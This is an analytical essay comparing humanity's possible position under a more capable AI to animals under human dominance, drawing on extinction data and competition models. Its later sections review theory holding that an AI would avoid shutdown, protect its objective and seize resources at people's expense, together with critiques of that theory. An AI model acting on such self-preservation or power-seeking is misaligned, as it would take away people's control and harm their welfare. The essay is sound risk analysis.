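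### Pets and domination

Owners usually want their dogs and cats to be happy, so pets are the best evidence that dependence can go well. A house cat has regular meals, a warm place to sleep and a vet. But some of what owners want can harm their pets. Many people like dogs with flat faces, which can make breathing difficult. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) estimated a median lifespan of 12.5 years for British dogs overall and 9.8 years for French bulldogs, a flat-faced breed. Flat faces are not the only possible cause of the difference, but breeders could select for healthier face shapes.

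Owners can also change their minds suddenly, even when their animals' behavior hasn't changed. In the first week of September 1939, before any bombs had fallen on London, people had about 400,000 of the city's cats and dogs killed, roughly a quarter of the total (Hilda Kean, *The Great Cat and Dog Massacre*, 2017). Many of these owners were fond of their animals, and some, expecting air raids and food shortages, thought a quick death would be kinder.

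The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that such an animal's position was insecure all along, although his theory concerns relations between people. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he ever uses it. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person to take account of the other's interests and opinions. Pettit concludes that the slave of a kindly master is unfree even if he does as he likes all his life, because he can do so only while the master allows it. Pettit's "domination" is narrower than dominance as defined earlier, because a party whose wishes usually prevail might still be subject to rules that it cannot break.

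British law forbids owners from treating their dogs cruelly but allows them to have a healthy dog painlessly put down. The law limits owners' power over their dogs but doesn't remove it, and humans alone decide what the limits are.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master will almost certainly never interfere, they argue, his power to do so takes away very little freedom. This is a good reply when the likelihood is tiny and stays that way, but a dependant can seldom check whether it is. Many years of their owners' conduct would have suggested that the London pets killed in 1939 were safe. Pettit also points out that people who live at another's mercy learn to flatter and to avoid giving offence.

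A dog probably loses little of what Pettit cares about, because it can't resent its legal status, contest a decision or wish it had a vote. People can do all of these things, so they would lose something that pets don't if machines kept them as comfortably as pets. Someone who thinks that only comfort and happiness matter will see little wrong with such a future, as long as the machines' objectives never change.

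*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a test for AI based on the human relationship with animals, in which researchers observe how a capable system treats weaker ones. In one example, a household robot works alongside a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs, so nothing obliges it to help the others. Researchers would score it on how far it uses the weaker machines for its own ends, how far it controls them, how far it cares for them without gaining from it, and how much priority it gives to preserving itself.

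To pass, a system must score highly on use, control and self-preservation, and its care score must fall in a middle range. A system that passes would therefore behave towards weaker systems much as people behave towards animals. The way people treat chickens is a reason not to find that reassuring. Bouneffouf and colleagues expect a system that passes to avoid domesticating people, but this doesn't follow from the scoring rule, and they ran no experiment that could settle the question.

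### Whether gorillas are a fair example

One could object that these animals are a biased selection, because people hunt, farm, guard or keep all of them. Most species have much less to do with people. Bees pollinate crops, so people have a reason to keep them alive. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers generally just avoid them. Most people never think about plankton. If mutual benefit, avoidance and neglect are far more common than ruin, perhaps people should expect one of the three from a more capable AI, even a misaligned one.

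The second part of the objection is that greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid it or work with it. Suppose people invented a device that could kill every jellyfish in a bay. The same technology would probably let a diver deal with just the one jellyfish in front of her, which would take less effort and serve her purposes just as well. On this view, an AI's great capability alone would not make ruin any more likely than it has been between other species.

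The objection is correct that gorillas are not typical, but counting species is a poor way to estimate the risk to any one of them. Most species are small creatures in the soil, the forest canopy or the sea, and what happens to them is weak evidence about an animal that lives where people want to build. It is better to find out which kinds of species do badly and then see how closely people resemble them.

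Even the overall count weakens the objection. By late 2025 the IUCN had assessed about 172,000 species and listed more than 48,000 of them, or 28%, as threatened with extinction. The share for all species could be quite different, because assessors have paid most attention to vertebrates and plants, but such losses would be hard to call negligible.

#### Body size

Large animals are especially at risk of extinction. William Ripple and colleagues (2019) found that 59% of the largest vertebrate species, which for mammals meant those of at least 100 kilograms, were threatened with extinction, compared with 21% of vertebrates as a whole. Marcel Cardillo and colleagues (2005) found that the risk to mammals rises sharply above a body weight of about three kilograms, partly because large mammals breed slowly and so take longer to replace their losses.

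People are large and breed slowly, but this evidence applies only partly to AI. In Ripple's study, people killing the animals for meat or body parts was a threat to almost every threatened species for which there were data, and an AI would have no use for meat. Slow breeding would still matter, because a human population takes decades to recover from a disaster, whatever caused it.

In an earlier study, published in 2017, Ripple's team found that the smallest vertebrates are also at high risk of extinction. Many are frogs and fish that live in a single valley or stream, where one farm or a polluted river can wipe out the species.

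#### Range and overlap

A wide range helps a species survive, because bad conditions in one place leave its members elsewhere unharmed. Tim Newbold and colleagues (2018) compared plants and animals at sites that people had converted to farms or towns with those at sites nearer their natural state. Widespread species tended to be more common at the converted sites, while species with small ranges tended to be rarer. People have one of the widest ranges of any large animal, so anything that wiped them out would have to reach almost everywhere. This wide range, which gorillas lack, makes human extinction less likely than a loss of numbers, welfare or autonomy.

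Other species can fare worse where they need the same land as people. Plumptre and colleagues mapped where Grauer's gorillas still live and found them mostly at high altitude, under thick tree cover and far from where people were clearing forest, which are the places people use least. Three such measures explained only 17% of the pattern, so the map doesn't prove that distance from people saved those gorillas, though we would expect this pattern if it had.

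The three examples in the objection look different once we consider how much each species' life overlaps with human activity. People can avoid jellyfish by leaving the water, and they seldom want what jellyfish live on. Plankton are safe from most human projects for a similar reason. People also ignored the tree snails of Moorea, in French Polynesia, but in 1977 officials released a predatory snail there to control a farm pest. Within about ten years, it had wiped out nearly all of the island's native tree snails in the wild. Being ignored is therefore safe only while the other party's projects happen not to overlap with what one needs to live.

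Bees' usefulness to people protects only some bee species. David Kleijn and colleagues reported in 2015 that 2% of wild bee species in the regions they studied made almost 80% of wild bee visits to crops. A farmer who cared only about pollination would have little reason to save the others.

#### Ability

Greater ability has also been less neutral than the objection suggests. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, whalers posed little threat to blue whales, which were too fast for rowing boats and usually sank when they died. Steamships and explosive harpoons then made it possible to catch them, and whalers kept the carcasses afloat by pumping air into them. Neither the whales nor the demand for oil had changed much, but because people could now catch blue whales, they hunted them almost to extinction.

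Later inventions helped whales, since cheap vegetable oil eventually replaced whale oil in margarine. This partly supports the claim that greater ability also widens the peaceful options. But the substitutes came after most of the killing, and nothing guarantees that they will come first in another case. Even when a peaceful option exists, the stronger party will choose it only if it is cheaper or if they care enough about the weaker party to pay more for it.

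#### Where people would fall

No single animal's position relative to humans would match people's position relative to a more capable AI. Unlike gorillas, people could make themselves understood, and they might have things to offer in return.

However, the needs of AI systems and people would initially overlap much more like those of people and gorillas than those of people and plankton. AI systems run on computers that occupy land people could use and draw on the same power stations as homes and factories. People would also be hard to ignore, because they might switch a system off or build a rival to it. An AI whose objectives needed little energy and nothing from people might leave them alone, as most people leave jellyfish alone. If its objectives required ever more land and power, its plans would soon involve the land where people live.

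## Harm by competition for resources, and how it differs from malice

A gorilla can die because loggers clear the forest where it feeds, because a hunter wants meat, or because it steps into a snare someone set for an antelope. None of these people has to want to harm gorillas. But they want different things, so different changes would stop them. Cheap timber from plantations might stop the loggers, but it would make no difference to the hunter.

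Premise 3 is that a dominant party can ruin a weaker one without malice, by competing with it for resources. Of the three deaths, only the one in the cleared forest involves competition. To see how well the premise fits the human record, we have to separate competition from the other ways a stronger party harms a weaker one.

### Five kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | What the stronger party wants | Example | What would stop it |
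|---|---|---|---|
| Taking what the weaker party needs | Land, food, water or energy | Farmers clear a forest | Another source of the same thing |
| Using the weaker party as a resource | Its body, products or labour | Whalers kill whales for oil | A better substitute |
| Side effects | Something unrelated | Ships bring rats to an island | A more careful way of doing the same job |
| Removing an obstacle or threat | Safety, or a free hand | Ranchers poison wolves | A fence, or proof that the animal is harmless |
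| Malice | The harm itself | Someone tortures a wolf for pleasure | A change in what the stronger party wants |

Resource competition is harm that one party does to another by using up or occupying something both need, so it covers only the top row. Habitat loss belongs in that row because loggers don't use the gorillas and would be just as content if the forest had never held any.

Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes a machine that uses people for the matter in their bodies. This is a less likely reason for conflict than competition for land, water and electricity, which people and machines would both need in large amounts. All the people alive weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of the cement the world makes in a year, so a machine that needed matter could find far more of it elsewhere.

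A party that uses another has some reason to keep it alive, while one that only competes with it for resources does not. Whalers, for example, need whales to stay in business.

Indifference and malice are attitudes, and they concern how much weight one party gives another's welfare. Suppose that a party chooses whatever maximises

its own gain + w × the other's welfare.

A party's w is zero if it is indifferent and negative if it is malicious. Most people's w for orangutans is probably positive but small. A malicious party will give something up to hurt another, whereas an indifferent party won't give up anything to cause the harm or to prevent it. Every kind of harm in the table except malice can therefore come from indifference, or from concern too weak to outweigh the gain.

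Writers on AI often use "indifference" to cover several of these kinds of harm at once. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the risks of AI come from indifference rather than malevolence, and compares them to three ways people harm animals. Two involve using animals as resources, since people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon and hunted the sea mink to extinction. The third is destroying anthills that are in the way of new motorways.

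Eden adds that a wider gap in intelligence may make the stronger party more indifferent, but the way people have treated animals gives this little support. People cage pigs and pamper guinea pigs, even though guinea pigs are no more intelligent. Public concern for whales grew enormously in the twentieth century, while whales' intelligence did not change.

### How one species displaces another

Ecologists distinguish two forms of competition. In *exploitation competition*, one species uses up a resource that another needs, and the two may never meet. In *interference competition*, members of one species keep others away from the resource by fighting, poisoning or crowding them.

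A species can also harm a competitor directly without malice, as barnacles do. In 1961, Joseph Connell reported on two kinds of barnacle competing for space on a Scottish shore. The larger kind grew over the smaller one, prised it off the rock or crushed it. Where Connell removed the larger barnacles, the smaller ones survived much further down the shore than they usually did.

In 1934, Georgy Gause studied exploitation competition in *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. He gave two species a fixed daily ration of bacteria. Each flourished alone, but when they shared a tube, one gradually disappeared. Biologists call this *competitive exclusion*. Two species that depend on exactly the same scarce resource cannot live together indefinitely in constant conditions. Gause also found a pair that could share a tube, because one species fed largely on yeast at the bottom while the other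 ate bacteria higher up.

#### Two worked cases

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard equations for competition in the 1920s. For two species with N₁ and N₂ members, they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂).

The left-hand side is how fast the species is growing or shrinking. The rate r is how fast it grows when it has plenty of room, and K is the number the area would support without the other species. The coefficient α₂₁ is how much each member of species 1 holds back species 2, compared with one more member of species 2. It is 0 if the two species share no needs, and 1 if a member of species 1 uses as much of what species 2 needs as a member of species 2 would.

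Suppose that the area could support 1,000 of species 1 alone or 500 of species 2 alone. Suppose also that each member of species 2 takes up half a place for species 1 (α₁₂ = 0.5), and each member of species 1 takes up 0.8 of a place for species 2 (α₂₁ = 0.8). When species 1 reaches 1,000, it takes up 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 places for species 2, which has only 500. Species 2 therefore keeps shrinking until it dies out. Species 2 can't drive out species 1 in the same way, because even 500 of species 2 would take up only 250 of species 1's 1,000 places.

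Now reduce α₂₁ to 0.3 and leave everything else alone. A full population of species 1 takes up only 300 of the 500 places, so species 2 can hold on. Both populations stop changing when

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = (500 − 300)/(1 − 0.15) ≈ 235

and N₁ is about 882. Species 2 survives, though with less than half the numbers it would have had on its own. With these values of K, the dividing line is at α₂₁ = 0.5. If α₂₁ were 0.45, species 2 would settle at about 65, and one hard winter might finish it off.

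Neither equation contains a term for hostility. The growth rates here affect only how long the outcome takes, not which species survive. Species 2 dies out in one case and survives in the other because the overlap in needs is different. This proves that overlap can be enough to destroy a species without any hostility. The equations don't rule out hostility between real competitors, because a species that fought its rivals would have a larger α.

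Besides overlap, the outcome depends on how much species 1 grows and where its extra food comes from. If species 1 invented farming and K₁ doubled to 2,000, an α₂₁ of 0.3 would be enough to wipe out species 2, because 0.3 × 2,000 is 600. But if all the extra food came from sources that species 2 had never used, the average member of species 1 would have half as much effect on species 2, α₂₁ would fall to 0.15, and species 2 would survive at about 216. Human populations have grown in both ways, by clearing wild land and by making fertiliser.

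#### Foresight, choice and law

The equations treat α and K as fixed, which is reasonable for barnacles. But people can notice that a species is declining and change what they do, and they can use less land each, for instance by eating beans instead of beef. A law that sets aside a park can keep people out long after moving in would have become profitable. The model therefore shows what happens if nobody intervenes, so it describes an indifferent party better than one that cares about the other species.

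Foresight can also make competition more harmful, because a party that plans ahead can remove a rival before any shortage occurs. A species in the model harms its rival only through consumption and crowding.

An AI system has no birth rate, so K would have to represent how much its objective requires. Nothing in the model suggests that this amount would be large.

### How ecologists rank the causes of wildlife loss

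In 2019, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research on nature for governments, ranked the causes of biodiversity loss since 1970 in its *Global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services*. On land and in fresh water, changes in land use had the largest effect, followed by direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging. At sea, direct exploitation had the largest effect, followed by changes in how people use the sea and coasts.

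These categories roughly match the kinds of harm. Land and sea use mostly means taking what other species need, and exploitation means using the species themselves as a resource. Pollution, climate change and invasive species are side effects.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, analysed the evidence behind that assessment more rigorously. They screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes, so a cause could not rank higher merely because more people had studied it. Land and sea use again ranked first, followed by exploitation and pollution, with climate change and invasive species lower down.

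Land and sea use ranked ahead of exploitation, but chance could easily have produced that lead. Exploitation ranked first in Africa and the Americas, although the differences between regions could also be due to chance. At sea, exploitation was clearly ahead, and climate change came second. The ranking also depended on the measure used. Climate change ranked last as a cause of falling populations but first as a cause of changes in which species live together. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order. Jaureguiberry and colleagues warn that researchers tend to monitor species that people already exploit, which may make exploitation look more important than it is.

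Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), in *The global human impact on biodiversity*, used data from 2,133 publications to compare places that people have affected with similar places that they have not. The affected sites had about 17% fewer species on average, and pollution and habitat change caused the largest losses. Pollution may rank so high partly because some studies were experiments that used heavy doses. The comparison also measures only how much damage a cause does where it occurs, not how much of the world it affects.

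#### Why extinctions have a different order

The order of causes changes again if we count only extinct species. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Most lived only on islands, according to Stolte (2025) in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, an account from the university's news service. The most common cause on the islands was invasive species, including rats, pigs and goats that people had brought. On the continents, habitat loss was the most important cause, and most of the extinctions were in fresh water.

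Islands make up 6.7% of the world's land but have had about 70% of documented extinctions since 1500, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, that have gone extinct since 1500. Of these, 76% lived only on islands.

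IPBES's *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems* attributes 60% of recorded extinctions at least partly to invasive species, but only 16% to invasive species alone. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Invasive Alien Species* lists several ways they cause harm, including eating native species, outcompeting them and spreading disease. When a rat brought by ship outcompetes a native mouse, the two animals are competing, but the harm to the mouse is a side effect of the sailors' voyage.

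Side effects were the leading cause of recorded extinctions, but the main danger to species now under threat is people taking their land. Stolte reports that most of these species live on the mainland and face the destruction of their habitat.

Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, argue that such rankings have little use in conservation and might mislead policymakers. The objection is fair if the aim is to save a particular species, because the global order may not apply where it lives. But a rough order is enough to test premise 3, and no ranking shows competition causing nearly all the harm.

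The rankings also record only what people did, not why, which is a more important limitation here. None of the five categories is malice, and none separates hunting for meat from killing an animal as a pest. The IUCN's list of threats puts both under the use of biological resources. To learn about motives, we have to look at individual cases.

### What people wanted

#### Land and timber

The ivory-billed woodpecker fed on beetle larvae in dying trees, so each pair needed several square miles of old forest. By the late 1930s, the best-known population in the United States lived in the Singer Tract in Louisiana, where a lumber company held the logging rights. Conservationists tried to buy part of the forest, and the governors of four states supported them. By the conservationists' account, the company's chairman replied that ethical considerations did not concern him. The logging continued.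 The last U.S. sighting that ornithologists generally accept was of a single female in the tract in 1944.

This is one of the clearest recorded cases of indifference, since the company had nothing against woodpeckers but refused to give anything up for them. It is less clear that competition alone caused the extinction, because hunters and collectors had already killed many of the birds elsewhere. Noel Snyder argued in 2007 that shooting did more damage to the species as a whole than logging.

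#### Meat

Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, grew to about eight metres long and grazed on seaweed around the Commander Islands, off Kamchatka. Europeans discovered it in 1741 and had wiped it out by 1768. Hunters seeking sea otter furs killed sea cows for food on the voyage. Many harpooned animals escaped and died at sea.

Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley estimated in 2006 that the hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the rate the population could sustain. Other researchers had suggested that the sea cows died out as a side effect of the loss of the otters, which allowed sea urchins to multiply and eat the seaweed. Turvey and Risley concluded that hunting alone was enough to cause the extinction.

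The case also shows why people may destroy a resource even when they have reason to preserve it. An animal predator usually becomes rarer when its prey does, which gives the prey a chance to recover. The fur hunters came for the otters and had other food, so the loss of the sea cows hardly affected how many hunters came. No single crew could save the sea cows by sparing them, because the next crew would kill them. In 1755 the engineer Pyotr Yakovlev asked the authorities in Kamchatka to restrict the hunt, apparently without result.

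#### An unintended disease

The Christmas Island shrew lived only on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean. It declined sharply after ships brought black rats that carried diseases new to the island, and cats and snakes later preyed on it. In 2025 the IUCN declared it extinct. Nobody had wanted the shrew, its food or its land, and few of the people responsible can have known it was there.

#### Safer sheep

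The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog. Sheep farmers blamed it for killing their animals, and between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid 2,184 bounties for dead ones. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936, two months after the species gained legal protection.

The farmers seem to have been largely wrong about the danger thylacines posed to their sheep. The historian Robert Paddle argued in 2000 that farmers exaggerated their losses and that dogs and thieves took many of the sheep. Marie Attard and colleagues modelled the thylacine's skull in 2011 and concluded that its jaws were suited to smaller prey. Disease may have contributed to the extinction, but Thomas Prowse and colleagues found in 2013 that hunting and the other effects of settlement could have caused it without an epidemic.

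A weaker party can lose everything because a stronger one mistakes it for a threat, as farmers did with thylacines. People might have more to fear from an AI than thylacines did from farmers, because people could pose a real threat to the AI by switching it off.

#### An end to smallpox

The campaign against smallpox was different because its aim was to make the virus extinct. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. The World Health Organization began its intensified programme in 1967, and vaccinators traced outbreaks from village to village until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

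Even the deliberate eradication of smallpox was not malicious. The campaign would have lost its purpose if the virus had turned harmless, and two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples for research. A virus presumably has no welfare, so the word "harm" fits it only loosely, but the case shows that one party can be determined to exterminate another without bearing it any ill will.

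#### Cruelty to wolves

People have also harmed animals out of malice. In *Of Wolves and Men* (1978), Barry Lopez describes Americans who set wolves on fire, or crippled them and then turned dogs loose on them. This took trouble and protected no more cattle than shooting the wolves would have. Such cruelty had little effect on the number of wolves, though, because ranchers and the government were already poisoning, trapping and shooting them on a huge scale to protect livestock.

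### The large mammals of the Ice Age

The greatest loss that people may have caused is also the most disputed. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) counted more than 150 genera of animals heavier than 44 kilograms on the continents 50,000 years ago. At least 97 of them had disappeared by 10,000 years ago, including mammoths, ground sloths and giant kangaroos.

Timing is the best evidence that people caused the extinctions of large animals. Large animals disappeared from Australia and the Americas after people arrived, but fared better in Africa, where they had long lived alongside people and their ancestors. Many had survived earlier climate changes. Mammoths lived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had vanished from the mainland. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared extinctions around the world and found a much stronger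 link with the spread of people than with changes in climate.

However, Donald Grayson and David Meltzer found in 2015 that there was convincing evidence of human hunting for only five of the roughly 37 genera lost in North America. The climate there was also changing quickly when the animals died out. Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that the decline of large mammals in North America followed changes in climate, not the growth of the human population.

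The lack of kill sites is weaker evidence against hunting than it seems, because bones rarely survive and slow-breeding species can die out under light hunting. New Zealand is a clearer case because the climate was fairly stable when people arrived in the thirteenth century. Within about two centuries, a population of a few thousand at most had wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds. People probably also played a large part in the Ice Age extinctions, with a changing climate making some species more vulnerable. If so, they hunted mostly for meat and may also have changed the vegetation with fire. These extinctions would then have resulted more from the use of animals and from side effects than from competition for resources.

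### How far "competition, not malice" is true

People have very often been cruel to animals, but it is hard to find a species that died out because people wanted its members to suffer. Competition for resources explains only part of the record. Taking land is the main threat to wildlife today and roughly level with exploitation as a cause of recent losses, but side effects did more of the damage on islands. More accurately, people ruined other species while pursuing aims unrelated to harming them or, with wolves and thylacines, to protect something else they valued.

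This correction doesn't refute Premise 3, which is only that competition *can* ruin a weaker party. But the other kinds of harm would not all apply equally to AI, since a machine would have little use for human meat or skins. Side effects deserve more attention than the word "competition" suggests, because heavy industry that suited machines might warm or poison the places where people live even if the machines were not competing for those places.

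Competition can also ruin a species without driving it extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that an AI catastrophe would require no hostility, but say that human extinction needs a separate argument, partly because people are so widely dispersed. The island record supports this caution, because most of the species that vanished had nowhere else to live. Competition alone would be more likely to affect people as in the second worked case, where the weaker species survives but loses more than half its population.

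## Whether an advanced AI would seek resources and disregard people

In the equations for competition, a species makes demands on its surroundings because it eats, breeds and fills available space. A machine does none of these things, so it might outdo people at planning and research and still seldom conflict with them, much as elephants seldom conflict with moths. People would then lose little even if the machine disregarded their welfare. The argument therefore depends on there being a reason why a machine would make large demands even though nobody built it to.

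### Why a harmless objective could call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any highly capable system would have incentives to keep itself running, keep its present objective and gather resources, because these things help with almost any objective. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with a system that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The system would protect itself without fearing death, because it would predict fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it. It would also protect its objective, because it would predict fewer paperclips if it stopped aiming to make them.

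Bostrom named the general thesis *instrumental convergence* in 2012. He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Even an innocent goal, unrelated to people or land, might lead an AI to seek resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the whole Earth into computers to help it search for a proof. The search requires computation, which takes chips and electricity, and more of both would make it faster.

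Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that some predictions about a system get easier as it becomes more capable, even though nobody can predict in detail what a machine cleverer than people would do. A person playing chess against a very strong program can't predict its next move but can confidently predict that it will win. Similarly, they think we could foresee that a capable system would gather resources without foreseeing how.

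The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the step in Bostrom's definition from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that was indifferent to people would lack at least the concern for their welfare, so whether an AI would seek resources at people's expense depends on whether it disregards them.

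### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the world into regions, each with various possible states. At every step, an agent picks an action for each region, and these actions can use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state, adds up the values and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. Suppose that people live in one such region, H.

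The agent gains nothing directly by acting in H, so one might expect it to stay away. But it can take resources from H and spend them in a region it does care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that all of its best plans will draw on H if these conditions hold:

1. Drawing resources from H pays for itself. The agent may have to spend something first, as people spend energy making solar panels, but it gets back at least as much.
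2. The agent can spare that first outlay, and what it gets from H is enough to carry out some further plan elsewhere.
3. The further plan achieves more than the agent could achieve elsewhere without anything from H.

They extend the result to an agent that does care somewhat about H. Let V be the best it can do elsewhere without H's resources, V* what it can do elsewhere with them, and d the largest difference that the state of H could make to it. It will still draw on H whenever

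V* > V + d.

For an indifferent agent, d is zero. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the condition more plainly: the resources must be useful enough to outweigh the effort of extracting them.

#### A small numerical instance

In the toy world that Benson-Tilsen and Soares use as an illustration, every region is a row of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It tries to get as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

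Suppose the agent cares only about region A, which has ten 0s, and that H also has ten bits. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn half of A's bits to change the other half, so it finishes with five 1s. If it burns all ten bits in H, it can change every bit in A and finish with ten 1s. V is 5 and V* is 10, so the agent burns all of H.

Suppose the agent has some concern for H, so that any disturbance of the region is as bad for it as losing three 1s. Stripping H still leaves it with 10 − 3 = 7, more than the 5 it gets by leaving H alone. It would leave H alone only if the penalty were more than five. People who like orangutans but still clear their forest are in a similar position.

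The agent also has to care about the right thing. If it valued 1s in H as well as in A, it would turn some of H's bits into 1s and burn others for the energy to do it. Residents who liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it either way.

But the outcome also depends on how much energy the agent can use. If A had only four 0s, the agent would burn four of the bits in H and gain nothing by burning the other six. The number of 0s in A corresponds to K, the amount an objective requires, in the earlier equations for competition. The model does not include an estimate of that amount for a real AI.

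#### How much the proof covers

The general proof is weaker than the toy world suggests. It guarantees only that the agent takes some action in H that yields resources, and putting solar panels on an empty roof would count. In the toy world, the agent ruins H because every bit it burns there is of some use to it elsewhere and the residents can't stop it.

The model's agent also finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, as well as that their agent sits outside the world it acts on and that the model treats rivals only crudely. They argue that a system that only approximates such an agent would take the same resources if it could work out how. This is plausible for a system that searches widely for the highest-scoring plan, but less so for one that mostly imitates the plans people would make, because people rarely consider dismantling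 the biosphere.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A second line of research examines what would be best for an agent across all the objectives it might have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study agents that move between a limited number of states and collect a reward in each, with the amounts set by a *reward function*. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how much reward an agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions.

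Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. The second agent has more power because it has more options, even though we haven't specified its goal.

In their main example, the agent can shut itself down for good or enter one of two rooms. An agent that cares about its average reward over a very long time can settle in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The left room also has a state that the agent can keep revisiting but can't stay in.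 If that state's reward is high enough, going back and forth is the best policy, so the agent should avoid shutdown in at least three quarters of cases.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the first action is best for at least as many of these rearranged reward functions as the second. They showed that avoiding shutdown in the example above is best for at least half of these functions, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to three quarters. The share can be far higher in a bigger world. The later paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

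These results are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that the best policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

#### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad argues that even a proof that most agents would avoid shutdown would not show that AIs are likely to try to disempower people. It would only explain why people might struggle to switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them. An agent could equally keep its options open to save whales or drink green tea.

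He also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how we count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, there are 103 in which the agent might settle, and the one with the highest reward is in Dreamland for 100/103, or 97%, of the rearrangements. By the same reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents should now go to Dreamland. If that's true, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it's false, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one idle state and a hundred, then we can learn little about shutdown from the original count.

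His last objection is that no agent acts on a rearranged version of its rewards. A system that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many hypothetical systems would not.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied similar questions using decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. He found that an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more options later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

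The objection about rearrangements is the most important, because it shows that we need to know how much control developers have over a system's objective. If they could choose it exactly, the share of possible objectives that favour shutdown would be irrelevant. The share would be a reasonable first guess at the chance that a system favours shutdown if developers could barely influence the objective, provided that we had some principled way of counting states. The theorems don't establish which case is closer to the truth.

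#### When power would attract almost any agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, addresses these criticisms and defends the part of the thesis he considers true. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards as they go, and defines power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes that the agent's objectives are chosen at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

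If one position offers every lottery that another does and more besides, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent improve on the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing come close to this second case, because they help with nearly everything. Staying alive usually does too.

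Most real choices are less clear, because each opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should prefer the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants one particular outcome should prefer the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown objectives will choose.

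Instrumental convergence is more informative when an agent could gain near-absolute power, because almost any agent would do better if it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting what an agent will do when it has many rivals of similar strength, because a bid for power is then risky.

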